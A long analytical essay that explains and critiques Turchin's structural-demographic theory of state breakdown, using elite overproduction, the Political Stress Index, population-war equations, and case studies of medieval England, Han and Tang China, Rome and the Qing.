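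Elite overproduction means that more people are able and eager to hold elite positions than there are positions. Some surplus always exists because ambition is common, so Turchin (2023), in *End Times*, reserves the term for cases in which the surplus is massive.

An example with invented numbers shows why the problem appears late. Suppose that 1,000 noble families share £100,000 a year in rent, or £100 each. Peasants become desperate for land, and total rents rise to £150,000. For a time each noble family receives £150. It raises more children, and its neighbors start to expect it to serve better food and live in a bigger house. Merchants and successful farmers buy land and join the nobility. Once there are 2,000 families, each receives only £75. The nobility as a whole is richer, but the typical family can no longer afford the way of life expected of its rank.

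Landlords thus prosper most when tenants are worst off, and it takes a generation or more for the number of landlords to outgrow their total income. If population then falls, landlords lose their high rents and cheap labor while their own numbers are still near the peak.

The theory of elite overproduction requires aspirants to multiply faster than elite posts, but the number of posts need not be fixed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) raises the objection that posts should grow with the population, leaving no shortage, and suggests several answers. A kingdom has one king and one chief minister however many people live in it. Noble children eat better than peasant children, so more of them survive, and a boom brings in newcomers as well. Expectations also rise in good times and are slow to come down. Fixed posts make the competition more bitter because a family can get a seat on the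 royal council only if another family does not, whereas all landlords can gain from rising rents.

When established families keep newcomers out of power, failed aspirants have a reason to seek support from the lower classes, and they can give a peasant revolt the leadership it would otherwise lack. In the early Roman Republic, patrician families shut out rich plebeians, who then led a long popular struggle against them. Hong Xiuquan, the failed examination candidate who led the Taiping, could write a doctrine and organize a government. Exclusion does not always lead to breakdown, however. Venice began to restrict its Great Council to established families in 1297 and faced an armed conspiracy in 1310, but the republic survived until 1797.

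### The Political Stress Index

Goldstone combined the three pressures into a single number for his study of the English Revolution of the 1640s. Turchin (2013), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History*, uses a modified version, the Political Stress Index:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, or mass mobilization potential, rises when wages fall behind output per head, when more people live in cities and when more of them are in their twenties. EMP, elite mobilization potential, rises when the average elite income falls relative to output per head and when there are more elites for each government post. SFD, state fiscal distress, is public debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by a measure of distrust in the state. (Turchin's draft calls this last term "trust", but it has to rise as trust falls or the formula would not work.)

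If each of the three parts starts at 1, the index is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and doubling all three raises it to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Adding the parts would give a rise only from 3 to 6. Addition would also give a state that scores 4, 1 and 1 the same total as one that scores 2, 2 and 2, while multiplication gives them 4 and 8. Multiplication therefore gives a higher score to moderate trouble in all three parts than to severe trouble in one.

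There is a reasonable argument for multiplying the three parts. Counter-elites find more followers when the poor are angry. Impoverished nobles press the state for salaries and pensions, which empties the treasury. A bankrupt government cannot pay soldiers to put down either group, while a solvent one might do so or buy off the leaders. But Turchin presents multiplication as an assumption, not a finding. He also weights the three parts equally because neither theory nor data indicates any other weights.

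He adds that the weights make little difference, since the three parts usually rise together. But this makes it hard to tell whether the theory needs all three. Multiplying the parts also compounds errors. If a historian overestimates each by 20%, the index comes out 73% too high. Even a perfect index would measure only the pressure on a state. The timing of a breakdown would still depend on a particular war or succession dispute.

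### England from the Black Death to the Wars of the Roses

Turchin and Nefedov's chapter *Medieval England* covers the best-documented part of this argument. The English population roughly tripled between 1086 and 1300, to perhaps 6 million. In Cambridgeshire, rent rose from 2–4 pence an acre in 1251 to about 12 pence in 1300. A typical tenant with 15 acres grew grain worth 45 shillings a year after setting aside seed. He owed 26 shillings to his lord, the church and the king, of which the king received only 1. That left 19 shillings' worth of grain, but his family needed about 24 shillings' worth to eat. Most of the gain went to landlords, and the average income of the great barons rose from £200 in 1200 to about £670 in 1300, more than doubling after inflation.

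Harvests failed disastrously in 1315 and 1316, and the population began to fall, but the landowning class kept growing. Records of the king's direct tenants suggest that births alone would have enlarged it by 40% between 1300 and 1350. The Black Death then made the imbalance between landowners and peasants worse. In 1349 it killed about 40% of parish clergy and probably a slightly larger share of peasants, but only 27% of the king's direct tenants and 8% of the peers. The surviving peasants could ask for higher wages and lower rents. Parliament tried to hold wages at the old level, but individual landlords needed workers and quietly paid more.

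War with France employed England's surplus elite for a time. More than 900 knights served in the campaign of Crécy and Calais in 1346–1347, when England had perhaps 1,250 knights in all. A knight earned between £6 and £18 for two or three months' service, when he needed about £20 a year to maintain his position, and he might also capture someone worth a ransom. England was fairly peaceful at home in these years. A large elite therefore does not in itself amount to elite overproduction, as long as it has enough to do.

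The French recovered most of their losses in the 1370s. A heavy poll tax set off the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. In 1399 Henry Bolingbroke took the throne from Richard II, who had seized his inheritance. Poorer gentry attached themselves to great lords, whose average retinue grew from about 50 men in the early fourteenth century to over 150 in the late fifteenth. The royal debt rose from £168,000 in 1433 to £372,000 in 1450, as England lost its lands in France for a second time. Between 1448 and 1455 at least a sixth of the peerage spent time in prison for disreputable conduct. Private feuds merged into the Wars of the Roses, which lasted on and off from 1455 to 1485.

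| | About 1300 | About 1400 | About 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Up to 6 million | About 2.5 million | About 2.3 million |
| Great lords | 200 | 73 (in 1436) | 60 |
| Knights and esquires | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| Lesser gentry | Perhaps 15,000 | 6,000–9,000 | 5,000 |

These figures give one knight or esquire for every 2,000 people in 1300, about every 1,000 in 1400, and about every 1,800 in 1500. This matches the theory's prediction of a surplus that appeared after the plague and was gone by the time peace returned. The surplus would be smaller if the historian Bruce Campbell is right that the population peaked at about 4.25 million, because the ratio in 1300 would then have been one for every 1,400 people.

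The great lords fit the theory less well. The number of families with a summons to Parliament fell from 147 in 1350 to 73 in 1425, thirty years before the first battle of the Wars of the Roses, and was still 71 in 1475. The decline before 1425 came mainly from a shortage of new families. Their number fell from 60 in 1300–1325 to 11 in 1400–1425, while between 40 and 51 families disappeared in every quarter-century. If too many magnates caused the civil wars, the wars should have come earlier. Turchin and Nefedov can reply that incomes from land were still falling and that the lesser ranks, who filled the retinues, were still too numerous. This is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from the lords who led the wars to their followers.

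The same evidence shows that elite overproduction is distinct from inequality. The gap between rich and poor was widest around 1300. Thomas, Earl of Lancaster, had an income of £11,000 a year in 1311, whereas the largest income that tax assessors recorded in 1436 was £3,230. Wages rose steeply between those dates. The worst fighting came after the gap had narrowed, when there were still many gentlemen and each had less to live on.

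Turchin and Nefedov also use the surplus elite to explain why the English population took so long to recover. By 1400 wages were high and land was cheap, but lasting growth did not resume until about 1480. They argue that disorder kept farmers off the land, as in 1451, when tenants near Exeter "dared not occupy" their fields because of a feud between two lords. But plague also kept returning, and it is a simpler explanation. The historian Robin Storey estimated that probably no more than 50,000 people ever fought in the Wars of the Roses. Turchin and Nefedov accept that the plague came from outside the English system, and that without it the population would have fallen more slowly and less far.

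### Fathers and sons

The violence in England came in waves, with a major rebellion or civil war roughly every 50 to 60 years. Turchin calls this shorter swing the fathers-and-sons cycle. Edward I raised more revenue and conquered Scotland, but his son Edward II lost Scotland, then lost his throne and his life in 1327. Edward III united the nobility and won much of France. His grandson Richard II quarreled with the nobles, who deposed him. Henry V won in France again, but England fell into civil war under his son Henry VI.

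His explanation compares political violence to an infection. As Slate Star Codex describes the model, most people start out uninvolved and a few are radicals. Radicals win over friends and provoke enemies, so the violence spreads. Eventually many people become so tired of it that they want peace on almost any terms, and they restrain the rest. When that generation dies, its children and grandchildren have no memory of civil war, and violence can spread again. This swing continues throughout the secular cycle, but the damage depends on the underlying pressure. The winners of English civil wars rarely killed defeated nobles before the early fourteenth century, but later they killed kings.

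The English evidence covers only three swings, and in each one a capable king was followed by a poor one and victories abroad were followed by defeats. This makes it hard to separate the effect of war-weariness from the effects of these other causes. Turchin also notes that the fifty-year swing does not appear in Chinese data on revolts and civil wars. The swing is therefore not a general feature of farming empires, and it does not help explain why Chinese dynasties fell when they did.

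### Who counts as an aspirant?

A critic can object that elite overproduction is too easy to find in hindsight. Most leaders of civil wars wanted more power than they had, so a historian who knows that a war broke out can always describe them as frustrated aspirants. Turchin concedes that no sharp line divides elites from other people and that aspirants always outnumber positions. The phrase "massively exceeds" sets no numerical threshold, so a supporter of the theory could call the same surplus normal in a quiet century and excessive in a violent one.

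The English figures leave much room for judgment. For the lesser gentry in the fourteenth century, one historian estimated 9,000–10,000 and another 18,000–20,000. Turchin and Nefedov settle on about 15,000, partly because they think landholders probably multiplied in step with the population. This is a sensible guess, but it builds part of the theory into the data. The dates are also open to argument. *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles* starts the medieval cycle in 1070 instead of 1150 and ends the next one in 1690 instead of 1730. A broadly favorable review of the book on Slate Star Codex raises the concern that Turchin and Nefedov could choose among many statistics for each country.

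The objection is weaker where a state counted its own candidates and posts, as imperial China did with its examinations. It would also be much weaker if researchers fixed their measures before they knew the outcome. Orlandi and Turchin did this for Japan in 2025 and plan to check their forecast after ten years.

### The circulation of elites

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had earlier argued that governing groups are always being replaced, a process he called the circulation of elites. He thought revolution became likely when this process slowed, so that incapable people collected at the top of society and capable ones at the bottom. Unlike Pareto's theory, which concerns the quality and turnover of the people in power, elite overproduction concerns how many people want power. It can therefore grow worse while new families are rising quickly, and rapid upward movement is one of its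 causes.

Jochim and Bornholdt (2025), in *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model*, tested whether elite rivalry alone can produce sudden collapses. Their simulation contains only elite members, 10,000 in the main example. Each has a political color, and links between them show who depends on whom. At each step, the program picks a random member and someone that member depends on. If their colors differ, the more powerful one removes the other and installs a supporter. If their colors match, the more powerful one gains another dependent. Occasionally a random member adopts an entirely new color, and new links form at random.

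These rules produce long periods in which one color dominates, followed by sudden collapse. Often another color takes over quickly. When new colors appear at close to a critical rate, collapse can instead lead to a long period in which no color has a majority, and above that rate the division is permanent. Jochim and Bornholdt also found that the colors of the ten members with the most dependents tend to change before the majority color does, so an observer could anticipate a collapse by watching only those ten.

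The model has no peasants, wages or treasury, and it was not fitted to any historical state. It also keeps the number of elite members constant, so it contains no elite overproduction, though the paper suggests this could be added. Collapse in the model requires only rivalry and a supply of new ideas. If real elites behave this way, some regimes could break down without a prior rise in any of the three pressures in the Political Stress Index.

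## A mathematical model of breakdown and recovery

In structural-demographic theory, population grows, the treasury fails and civil war follows. This description does not show that the sequence would repeat, because a society might instead settle into lasting poverty, as in Usher's stationary state. To find out whether it would, Turchin and Korotayev (2006) turned part of the theory into three equations in *Population Dynamics and Internal Warfare*. The equations track the population *N*, the state's accumulated reserves *S* (in grain, for example) and the intensity of internal war *W*, which covers revolts and civil wars. The model leaves out foreign wars and has no separate elite, so it does not include elite overproduction.

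### The three equations

The model starts with the surplus, the food that farmers grow beyond what they need to stay alive. The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Turchin and Korotayev therefore assume that the surplus per person shrinks steadily as the population *N* grows. It is proportional to 1 − *N*/*K*, where *K* is the carrying capacity, the population at which no surplus remains.

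The state takes a fixed share of the surplus in tax. Its revenue is *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *r* is the tax per person when land is plentiful. Its spending is *bN*, because more people require more soldiers, officials and public works. Reserves grow or shrink by the difference:

d*S*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *bN*

Internal war depends on three things. New conflicts break out at a rate *aN*², on the reasoning that in a population twice as large there are twice as many people and each of them runs into twice as many others. Existing conflicts die down at a rate *fW* as the fighters grow tired. The state suppresses war in proportion to its reserves, because it can pay troops:

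d*W*/d*t* = *aN*² − *fW* − *qS*

The *N*² term is the weakest of these. *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies* (Turchin 2009) calls it "a very crude analogy" with colliding molecules, but reports that other versions gave the same kind of result.

War then affects the population in two ways. It kills people, at a rate *mW* per head. It also lowers the carrying capacity, from *K*₀ in peacetime to *K*₀ − *cW*, because farmers abandon exposed fields and nobody repairs the canals. After the Roman Empire fell, for example, many Italians moved to hilltops they could defend. With *g* for the growth rate when land is plentiful, the population equation is:

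d*N*/d*t* = *gN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *mNW*, with *K* = *K*₀ − *cW*

Without war this is the logistic equation. None of the three quantities can fall below zero, so the state cannot borrow. (The letters here are simpler than the original ones. Turchin and Korotayev write ρ₀ for *r* and β for *b*.)

Turchin and Korotayev's equations keep tax and spending rates constant, so they describe what happens when a government does not respond to a deficit. Real governments can respond, as Zhang Juzheng's reforms under the Ming showed. Roman and Palmer (2019), in *Growth and Decline*, built a separate model of the Western Roman Empire and concluded that different fiscal and military policies could probably have prolonged it by several centuries.

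### When reserves begin to fall

Reserves stop growing when revenue equals spending, that is, when *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) = *bN*. Dividing both sides by *N* and rearranging gives:

*N* = *K*(1 − *b*/*r*)

If spending per person is a quarter of the low-density tax rate (*b*/*r* = 0.25), reserves begin to fall when the population reaches 75% of the carrying capacity. Farmers still produce a surplus at that point, and the population is still growing. But revenue has been falling since the population passed half the carrying capacity, because beyond that level each new taxpayer reduces what the others can pay by more than he contributes.

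An example with invented numbers shows how long the process takes. Suppose the land can support 100 million people, *r* is one bushel of grain a year and *b* is a quarter of a bushel. The country starts with 20 million people and an empty treasury, the growth rate *g* is 2% a year, and there is no war. The population after *t* years is then 100/(1 + 4e^(−0.02*t*)) million. If *x* stands for *N*/*K*, adding up the yearly balances gives reserves of:

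*S* = (*rK*/*g*) × [(*x* − 0.2) − (*b*/*r*) ln(0.8/(1 − *x*))]

| Year | Population (millions) | Revenue (million bushels) | Spending | Balance | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16.0 | 5.0 | +11.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 24.1 | 10.1 | +14.0 | 654 |
| 100 | 65 | 22.8 | 16.2 | +6.6 | 1,215 |
| 124 | 75 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 0 | 1,296 |
| 150 | 83 | 13.8 | 20.8 | −7.0 | 1,204 |
| 200 | 93 | 6.4 | 23.3 | −16.9 | 582 |
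| 231 | 96 | 3.6 | 24.1 | −20.4 | 0 |

Reserves peak in about year 124 and run out in about year 231, when the population is at 96% of the carrying capacity. The treasury takes 72 years to lose the first half of its reserves and only 35 to lose the rest. In year 150 it still holds nearly 58 years' worth of spending, and the yearly deficit is less than 1% of the reserves. The yearly balance gives a much earlier warning than the size of the reserves because it starts getting worse in about year 44.

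The long delay requires the state to build up reserves that peak at about 52 times the highest annual revenue, which few courts could have managed. If a ruler spent each year's surplus on palaces or foreign wars, the state would have no reserves when the deficits began, and the crisis would come in year 124 instead of year 231. Full reserves also don't guarantee peace, since the Sui fell despite having full granaries, which in the model would have kept the rebels down.

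The dates also depend heavily on the cost of government. If *b*/*r* is 0.5, reserves peak in year 69 and run out by year 115. If it is 0.1, they last until about year 480. The dates are inversely proportional to the growth rate. Halving it to 1% doubles every date, and a population of AI systems that grew ten times as fast would pass through the same stages in a tenth of the time.

The Later Han shows such a delay. Nefedov cites figures in which the population rose by 23% between AD 88 and 105 while farmland grew by only 2%. In his simulation, which has more detail about farming, peasants used up their own grain stocks by about 102. According to historical records, the state granaries that fed them during famines were empty some time after 157, and the great revolt came in 184, about eighty years after the peasants' stocks ran out in the simulation. Nefedov used trial and error to choose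 an important setting, how sharply deaths rise in a famine, so the match between his calculated population and the recorded one is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why the society overshoots

Hunger alone would not produce a cycle, because it limits growth without delay and the population levels off. Reserves introduce a delay because they are the sum of all past surpluses and deficits, and so they peak just when the state begins to spend more than it collects. For another century in the example, the state keeps the peace with its savings, and the population continues to grow past the level that current taxes could support.

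When the state runs out of money, war and falling revenue reinforce each other. War drives farmers off the land, which cuts the surplus and therefore revenue, and a poorer state is less able to stop the war. The fighting also continues after the crowding that caused it has eased, so the population falls well below the level at which the trouble began.

The model does have a point at which everything would stay constant. Niemeyer and Niemeyer (2015), in *Generating upward sweeps in population using the Turchin-Korotayev model*, calculated it with values that Turchin had supplied privately, as the full list does not appear in the published papers. At this point the population is at 73% of its peacetime limit, reserves are small, and constant low-level war cancels out population growth. (Their general formula contains an error, but the numbers are right.) The balance is unstable. By their figures,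 a small disturbance doubles in about four years, and the society ends up in a repeating cycle.

Simulating the equations with those values, including growth of 1.5% a year, gives a cycle of roughly 260 years. Internal peace lasts about 235 of those years. The civil war lasts less than thirty years and kills about two-thirds of the population. Turchin reports cycles of roughly 200 years for growth rates between 1% and 2%.

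Turchin and Korotayev also modeled societies without a state, using only population and war. Both still rise and fall in this model, but the swings die out unless outside shocks keep restarting them. In the version with a state, the government uses its treasury to suppress the small conflicts that would otherwise have limited population growth, so peace lasts a long time but the eventual crash is much larger.

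For some parameter values, the swings die away in the version with a state too. Wittmann and Kuehn (2024), in *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics*, found the same in an alternative model of population and state wealth, where lasting cycles appear only when certain quantities pass critical values. The theory therefore allows for cycles but does not make them inevitable, and evidence is needed to determine whether a particular empire was in the cycling range.

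### Population and war at the same date

The delay makes the theory harder to test, because crowding can cause war even if more crowded societies don't have more war at a given time. Turchin and Korotayev found practically no relationship between crowding and war in a standard sample of the world's cultures (a rank correlation of 0.04, *p* = 0.59). Earlier anthropologists had taken similar results as a reason to doubt that population pressure causes war.

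But the model would produce a similar result even though it assumes that crowding causes war. In the simulated cycle, the population passes through half of its peacetime limit twice. There is no war when it passes that level on the way up, but on the way down war is close to its peak and kills nearly 6% of the people each year. A researcher who compared only population and war in the same year would see little relationship between them, because the two cases would offset each other.

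A caterpillar that eats larch needles in the Swiss Alps is a less disputed example. Its numbers rise and fall every eight or nine years, and the numbers of the wasps that prey on it do the same about two years later. A model based on the wasps accounts for almost 95% of the variation in caterpillar numbers, yet the two counts for the same year are only weakly, and negatively, correlated. The right test for population and war is therefore whether a large population is followed by rising war, and war by a falling population.

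This reasoning removes an objection to the theory but doesn't provide evidence for it, because the correlation would also be near zero if population and war were unrelated.

### Recovery without rivals

Recovery begins before the war ends. Spending falls as the population shrinks, and each survivor has more land and so produces a larger surplus. In the simulation, revenue overtakes spending again about sixteen years after the treasury runs out of money, when the population is a little under half of its peacetime limit. The state starts to save and uses the savings to pay for troops, and the war ends within another ten years. Farmers then return to the abandoned fields, and the next cycle begins.

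Korotayev (2005), commenting on a companion article by Turchin, praised this approach for explaining why populations do not recover immediately after a collapse. In earlier models such as Nefedov's, growth resumed as soon as the famine ended. Korotayev pointed out that in reality a long period of internal war always comes between collapse and recovery.

The explanation works only if taxes go to a single treasury throughout the war. In the equations, war reduces revenue by shrinking the farmed area, but the state still takes its usual share of the remaining surplus. In an actual civil war, rebels and governors collect much of that money and use it to pay their own soldiers. The model also assumes that the state's reserves reduce violence. But if the region has split into three kingdoms, one with a full treasury may use it to invade another, so larger reserves could increase violence.

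In the model, "recovery" means the return of population, revenue and internal peace. It does not include reunification, because the number of rulers is not a variable. The closest historical match is the Han restoration after AD 23, when the same family regained power and the population grew again. The revolt of 184 led to the long division that ended only in 589. The three equations do not distinguish the two cases. Bennett (2016), in *The Spread of Agrarian States*, notes that most versions of the theory have dealt only with single, isolated states whose carrying capacity or size is fixed.

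### England, Han, Tang and Rome

Turchin and Korotayev tested their predictions on four societies. They expected the theory to work best where outsiders had little influence. England was an island, and the Roman and Chinese empires were very large and had few serious rivals, so the test is relevant to unified empires, but its results may not carry over to an ordinary state. In a preliminary look at medieval England, the plague and the wars in France had much larger effects.

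For England, Turchin and Korotayev used the years 1450–1800. The population figures after 1540 come from parish records of baptisms, marriages and burials and are probably the most accurate for any country before 1800. They adjusted the figures for rising wheat yields, to measure population relative to how much food the land could produce. For instability, they scored each year one if there was a civil war or rebellion and zero if there was not.

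The two Chinese tests, on the Han (200 BC–AD 300) and the Tang (600–1000), use population estimates by Zhao and Xie and a count of internal wars that J. S. Lee published in 1931. For Rome, the archaeologist Tamara Lewit had calculated the proportion of excavated settlements occupied in each period. Turchin and Korotayev compared this with the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's index of internal warfare. Because the Roman population data were so rough, they tried only to predict instability.

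The test uses two regressions. One predicts the population at a given date from the population and the level of war thirty years earlier, about one human generation. The other predicts war from the same two earlier values. A delay of twenty years gave similar results. To cross-validate the regressions, Turchin and Korotayev split each series in half, fitted the equations to one half and used them to predict the other.

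| Society | Predicted quantity | Variance explained | Correlation when the first half predicts the second | Correlation when the second half predicts the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Population | 93% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| England | Instability | 85% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Han China | Population | 42% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Han China | Instability | 78% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Tang China | Population | 64% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
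| Tang China | Instability | 63% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Rome | Instability | 63% | 0.66 | Not significant |

As predicted, high population also led to more war, and war led to lower population. The Han data show why the delay matters. Population and war at the same date had a slightly negative relationship that explained only 9% of the variation. But population explained 72% of the variation in how fast war was increasing or decreasing.

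These percentages are high for ancient data, but they overstate the link between population and war because each regression also includes the earlier value of the quantity it predicts. England's population in 1700, for example, is a good guide to its population in 1730 without any information about rebellions. Turchin and Korotayev nevertheless attribute about two-thirds of the variation in the Tang data to feedback between population and war. The better measure is how much the prediction improves when war is added to past population, or population to past war. They report that this improvement was statistically significant in all seven cases.

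A larger gap is that the four tests use data on *N* and *W* but not on the treasury, *S*, so they cannot show that wars broke out because reserves had run out. The simpler model without a state also predicts that war will lag behind population. The tests therefore support a delayed connection between population and war, which is only part of what the three equations describe.

The choice of periods also matters. Turchin and Korotayev left out the years 300 to 600 because the population estimates are so uncertain. That is a good reason, but it removes the longest period in which recovery failed to restore unity. They also stopped at 1000, because China's carrying capacity did not stay fixed after that. According to Turchin, its population peaked at 50–60 million several times before the eleventh century, at 100–120 million in the twelfth and at more than 400 million in the nineteenth, helped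 at first by the settlement of the south and better varieties of rice. The test therefore excludes the Ming and the Qing, two of the four longest-lasting unified empires.

### The problem of smoothed data

The most serious statistical objection is to how Turchin and Korotayev smoothed their data. A list of ones and zeros jumps about too much for this kind of regression, so they spread each rebellion over the surrounding years. For England the smoothing was 50 years wide, longer than the 30-year delay in the test. The instability scores for 1640 and 1670 therefore reflect many of the same events, and the earlier score partly predicts the later one for that reason alone. If the smoothing runs in both directions, as it usually does, a rebellion also raises the score for years before it happened.

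For China, they smoothed the war counts over 20 years and filled the gaps between population estimates by drawing a smooth curve from one estimate to the next. This turns a handful of estimates into a value for every decade without adding information. Standard significance tests treat these values as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The English series contains fewer than twelve separate thirty-year steps, and the Han series contains only two cycles.

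Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge the problem and use cross-validation to address it. An equation that merely fitted accidents in one half of the data should fail in the other half. Theirs mostly did not, with eight of the fourteen correlations at 0.80 or higher. But they smoothed both halves, and a smooth series is easy to predict from its own recent past. A fairer test would compare the model with a simple forecast that the next thirty years will resemble the last thirty, and their table of results does not include this comparison.

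One way around the difficulty is to use the raw counts. A later paper, *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026), counted violent events in five-year blocks and tested whether violent blocks tended to follow one another. In Lee's Chinese data they clearly did. The correlation between one block and the next was 0.65, and it was still 0.55 after trends longer than a century were removed. In Sorokin's data, removing those trends lowered the correlation from 0.11 to 0.08 for England and from 0.32 to 0.05 for Rome.

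The waves of war in China are therefore real, but smoothing may have created much of the wave in England and Rome. The English comparison is not exact, because Sorokin included minor disorders and Turchin and Korotayev took most of their English events from a different list. In periods of division, Lee's counts include wars between rival Chinese states, so they do not measure only revolts against a central government. A tendency for violent years to cluster over a few decades is also not the same as a two-century cycle. Jochim and Bornholdt present a model alongside these counts. Like their earlier simulation of elite rivalry, it produces bursts of conflict without population growth or a treasury.

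Turchin's second approach also avoids smoothing. He divided each unified Chinese dynasty into phases of population growth and decline, then counted the internal wars in Lee's data. In all eight cases, from the Western Han to the Qing, the decline phase had more wars per decade, with an average of 11.3 against 3.4 in the growth phase. Seven cycles in England, France, Rome and Russia showed the same pattern, with 3.8 against 0.6.

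This result is robust, but much of it may reflect the damage war does to population. Civil wars kill people, and Turchin accepts that they also stop officials from counting the survivors. The Tang decline phase runs only from 750 to 770, little more than the An Lushan rebellion and its aftermath. The more disputed half of the theory, that crowding leads to war, depends on the regressions, which use smoothed data.

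Other tests of models like this one have had mixed results. *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles* found that a related model by Turchin, with six adjustable parameters, matched English population data as well as an arbitrary curve with ten, though the data covered only two cycles. *Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) tested a different set of equations for state collapse on yearly data from many countries. Its structural measures helped to identify which countries were at risk, but the equations failed to reproduce any country's year-to-year changes.

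## The fall of the Qing as a test case

Turchin and Korotayev's tests stopped at the year 1000 and used no data on state finances. The Qing dynasty (1644–1912) allows a fuller test because it left records of its farmland, examinations and treasury. Orlandi and colleagues used these records to calculate the Political Stress Index for each decade from 1640 to 1910 and checked whether it predicted rebellion. The index is the product of immiseration, elite competition and fiscal distress.

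### Farmland, degrees and the treasury

For immiseration they used arable land per head, since most Chinese people lived by farming. The less land per person, the higher the measure.

| Year | Population (millions) | Arable land (million mu) | Mu per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 120 | 1,036 | 7.87 |
| 1766 | 200 | 1,036 | 4.98 |
| 1790 | 300 | 1,009 | 3.35 |
| 1812 | 350 | 1,050 | 2.89 |
| 1887 | 400 | 1,126 | 2.78 |

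Population more than tripled while farmland grew by 9%. These figures are rough. In the first row, 1,036 million mu divided among 120 million people comes to 8.6 mu each, not the figure listed, and the paper's text dates the first and last figures for land per head to 1736 and 1851 instead of 1600 and 1887. The timing of the population growth is also disputed. *China's extraordinary population expansion and its determinants during the qing period, 1644-1911* (Deng and Shengmin, 2019) describes a fourfold rise between about 1750 and 1850, whereas the table allows little more than a doubling after 1766. A later and faster rise would mean that more of the population pressure came just before the great rebellions.

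The measure of elite competition was the number of top examination degrees, called *jinshi*, per head of population. Candidates had to pass local examinations for the lowest degree, then a provincial examination, and then the metropolitan examination in Beijing, which the court normally held every three years. Passing that led to the *jinshi* and a good chance of high office.

| Year | Pass rate | Degrees awarded | Metropolitan candidates |
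|---|---|---|---|
| 1691 | 6.2% | 154 | 2,500 |
| 1737 | 6.4% | 321 | 5,000 |
| 1742 | 5.2% | 310 | 5,993 |
| 1850 | 3.5% | 209 | 6,000 |
| 1890 | 5.5% | 328 | 6,000 |

Rich families could also buy a degree. Among the officials in one set of lists, 22.4% had bought a degree in 1764, 29.3% in 1840 and 51.2% in 1871. Each list covers only about 2,000 men, whereas *Organizational Demography of the Qing Civil Service, 1830–1911* (Campbell and Gao, 2023) puts the number of officials with formal appointments at about 13,000. Most of the increase also came after 1840, when the court was selling degrees to pay for wars, so it was more a result of the crisis than a cause.

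Fiscal distress is the government's deficit divided by its revenue. From 1681 to 1840 the Qing usually took in more than it spent, even though it fought expensive wars. Suppressing the White Lotus rebellion around 1800, for example, cost about 53 million taels. After 1840 spending grew much faster than revenue. The court was committed to light taxes and had no central bank to borrow from until 1905, so it depended heavily on its reserves and on selling degrees.

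### The Taiping war

The Taiping war of 1851–1864 seems to match structural-demographic theory closely. The rebel leader, Hong Xiuquan, had failed the civil service examinations, and his cousin Hong Rengan had failed them five times. Orlandi and colleagues report that almost all of the highest-ranking leaders had also failed. Farmers, miners and charcoal burners made up much of the rebel army.

The leaders fit the theory less well on a closer look. Yang Xiuqing, who commanded the Taiping forces until his rivals killed him in 1856, had been a charcoal burner himself. Hong Rengan reached the rebel capital only in 1859, eight years into the war. Hong Xiuquan had failed the examinations at the lowest level, so he never got to compete for the highest degree, the only one the index counts. Orlandi and colleagues argue that competition grew at the other levels too. The number of candidates in the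 Beijing provincial examination rose from 6,000 in 1654 to 13,000 in 1874, and the pass rate fell from 4.6% to 1.8%.

The war wrecked the state's finances. The rebels overran the lower Yangzi valley, which had supplied much of the court's tax and grain. The court then paid its soldiers and officials with debased coins and paper money not backed by silver, which some merchants refused to take. Suppressing the revolt cost more than 290 million taels, or about seven years of revenue at the prewar rate of roughly 40 million a year. The court had already sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850, and it sold more during the war. The sales eased the shortage of money but worsened elite competition by adding to the number of degree-holders with no post.

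### Twenty-eight decades

To measure unrest, Orlandi and colleagues listed 57 internal conflicts and counted the years each one lasted. A three-year rebellion adds three "instability-years", and two rebellions in the same year add two. Over 28 decades, the index accounted for about half of the variation in this count (adjusted *R*² = 0.5, *p* = 0.00002). No single part of the index, and no pair of its three parts, did as well.

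The best predictor of unrest was the index's value one decade earlier. This version of the test also controlled for the previous decade's unrest, so the result does not come only from rebellions that continued from one decade into the next. Drought, famine and foreign war had no significant effect.

This is better evidence for the theory than the earlier Chinese tests because it includes the elite and the treasury. How much better depends on whether the index measures three separate pressures.

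### Population enters twice

Both immiseration and elite competition have population in the numerator. If *N* is population, *A* is arable land, *J* is the number of *jinshi* degrees awarded each year and *D* is the deficit as a share of revenue, then:

Index = (*N*/*A*) × (*N*/*J*) × *D* = *N*²*D*/(*AJ*)

Farmland hardly changed, and the number of degrees fluctuated but did not grow in proportion to population. The index is therefore roughly proportional to the deficit times the square of the population. If the population doubles and nothing else changes, the index quadruples, even if nobody has checked whether there are more aspirants.

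Orlandi and colleagues had no reliable yearly count of aspirants, so they assumed that the number of potential candidates grew with the population. But in their own figures, the number of candidates for the metropolitan examination barely changed, from 5,993 in 1742 to 6,000 in 1850. The pass rate fell because the court awarded a third fewer degrees. Only men with a provincial degree could enter this examination, so the surplus probably built up at the lower levels. In Shandong and Sichuan, the number of provincial candidates tripled between the mid-eighteenth and late nineteenth centuries, while the number of degrees did not increase. Elite overproduction may well have been real, but the index of it is based mostly on population.

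The timing also fits poorly. In the table, nearly nine-tenths of the fall in land per head had happened by 1790, sixty years before the Taiping war, when China was still fairly peaceful. Other evidence on living standards points to a later decline. Prison records from the Australian colony of Victoria suggest that unskilled Chinese laborers averaged 164 cm in height in 1810–1850 but less than 162 cm at the end of the century. On this evidence, people's physical condition worsened after the index had peaked.

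A reasonable reading of the theory is that crowding makes a society vulnerable and something else then sets off the revolt. The index supports this reading, because population alone predicts unrest less well than the full product does. But this means that the improvement in prediction, and most of the timing, comes from the deficit.

### Deficits, surpluses and trends

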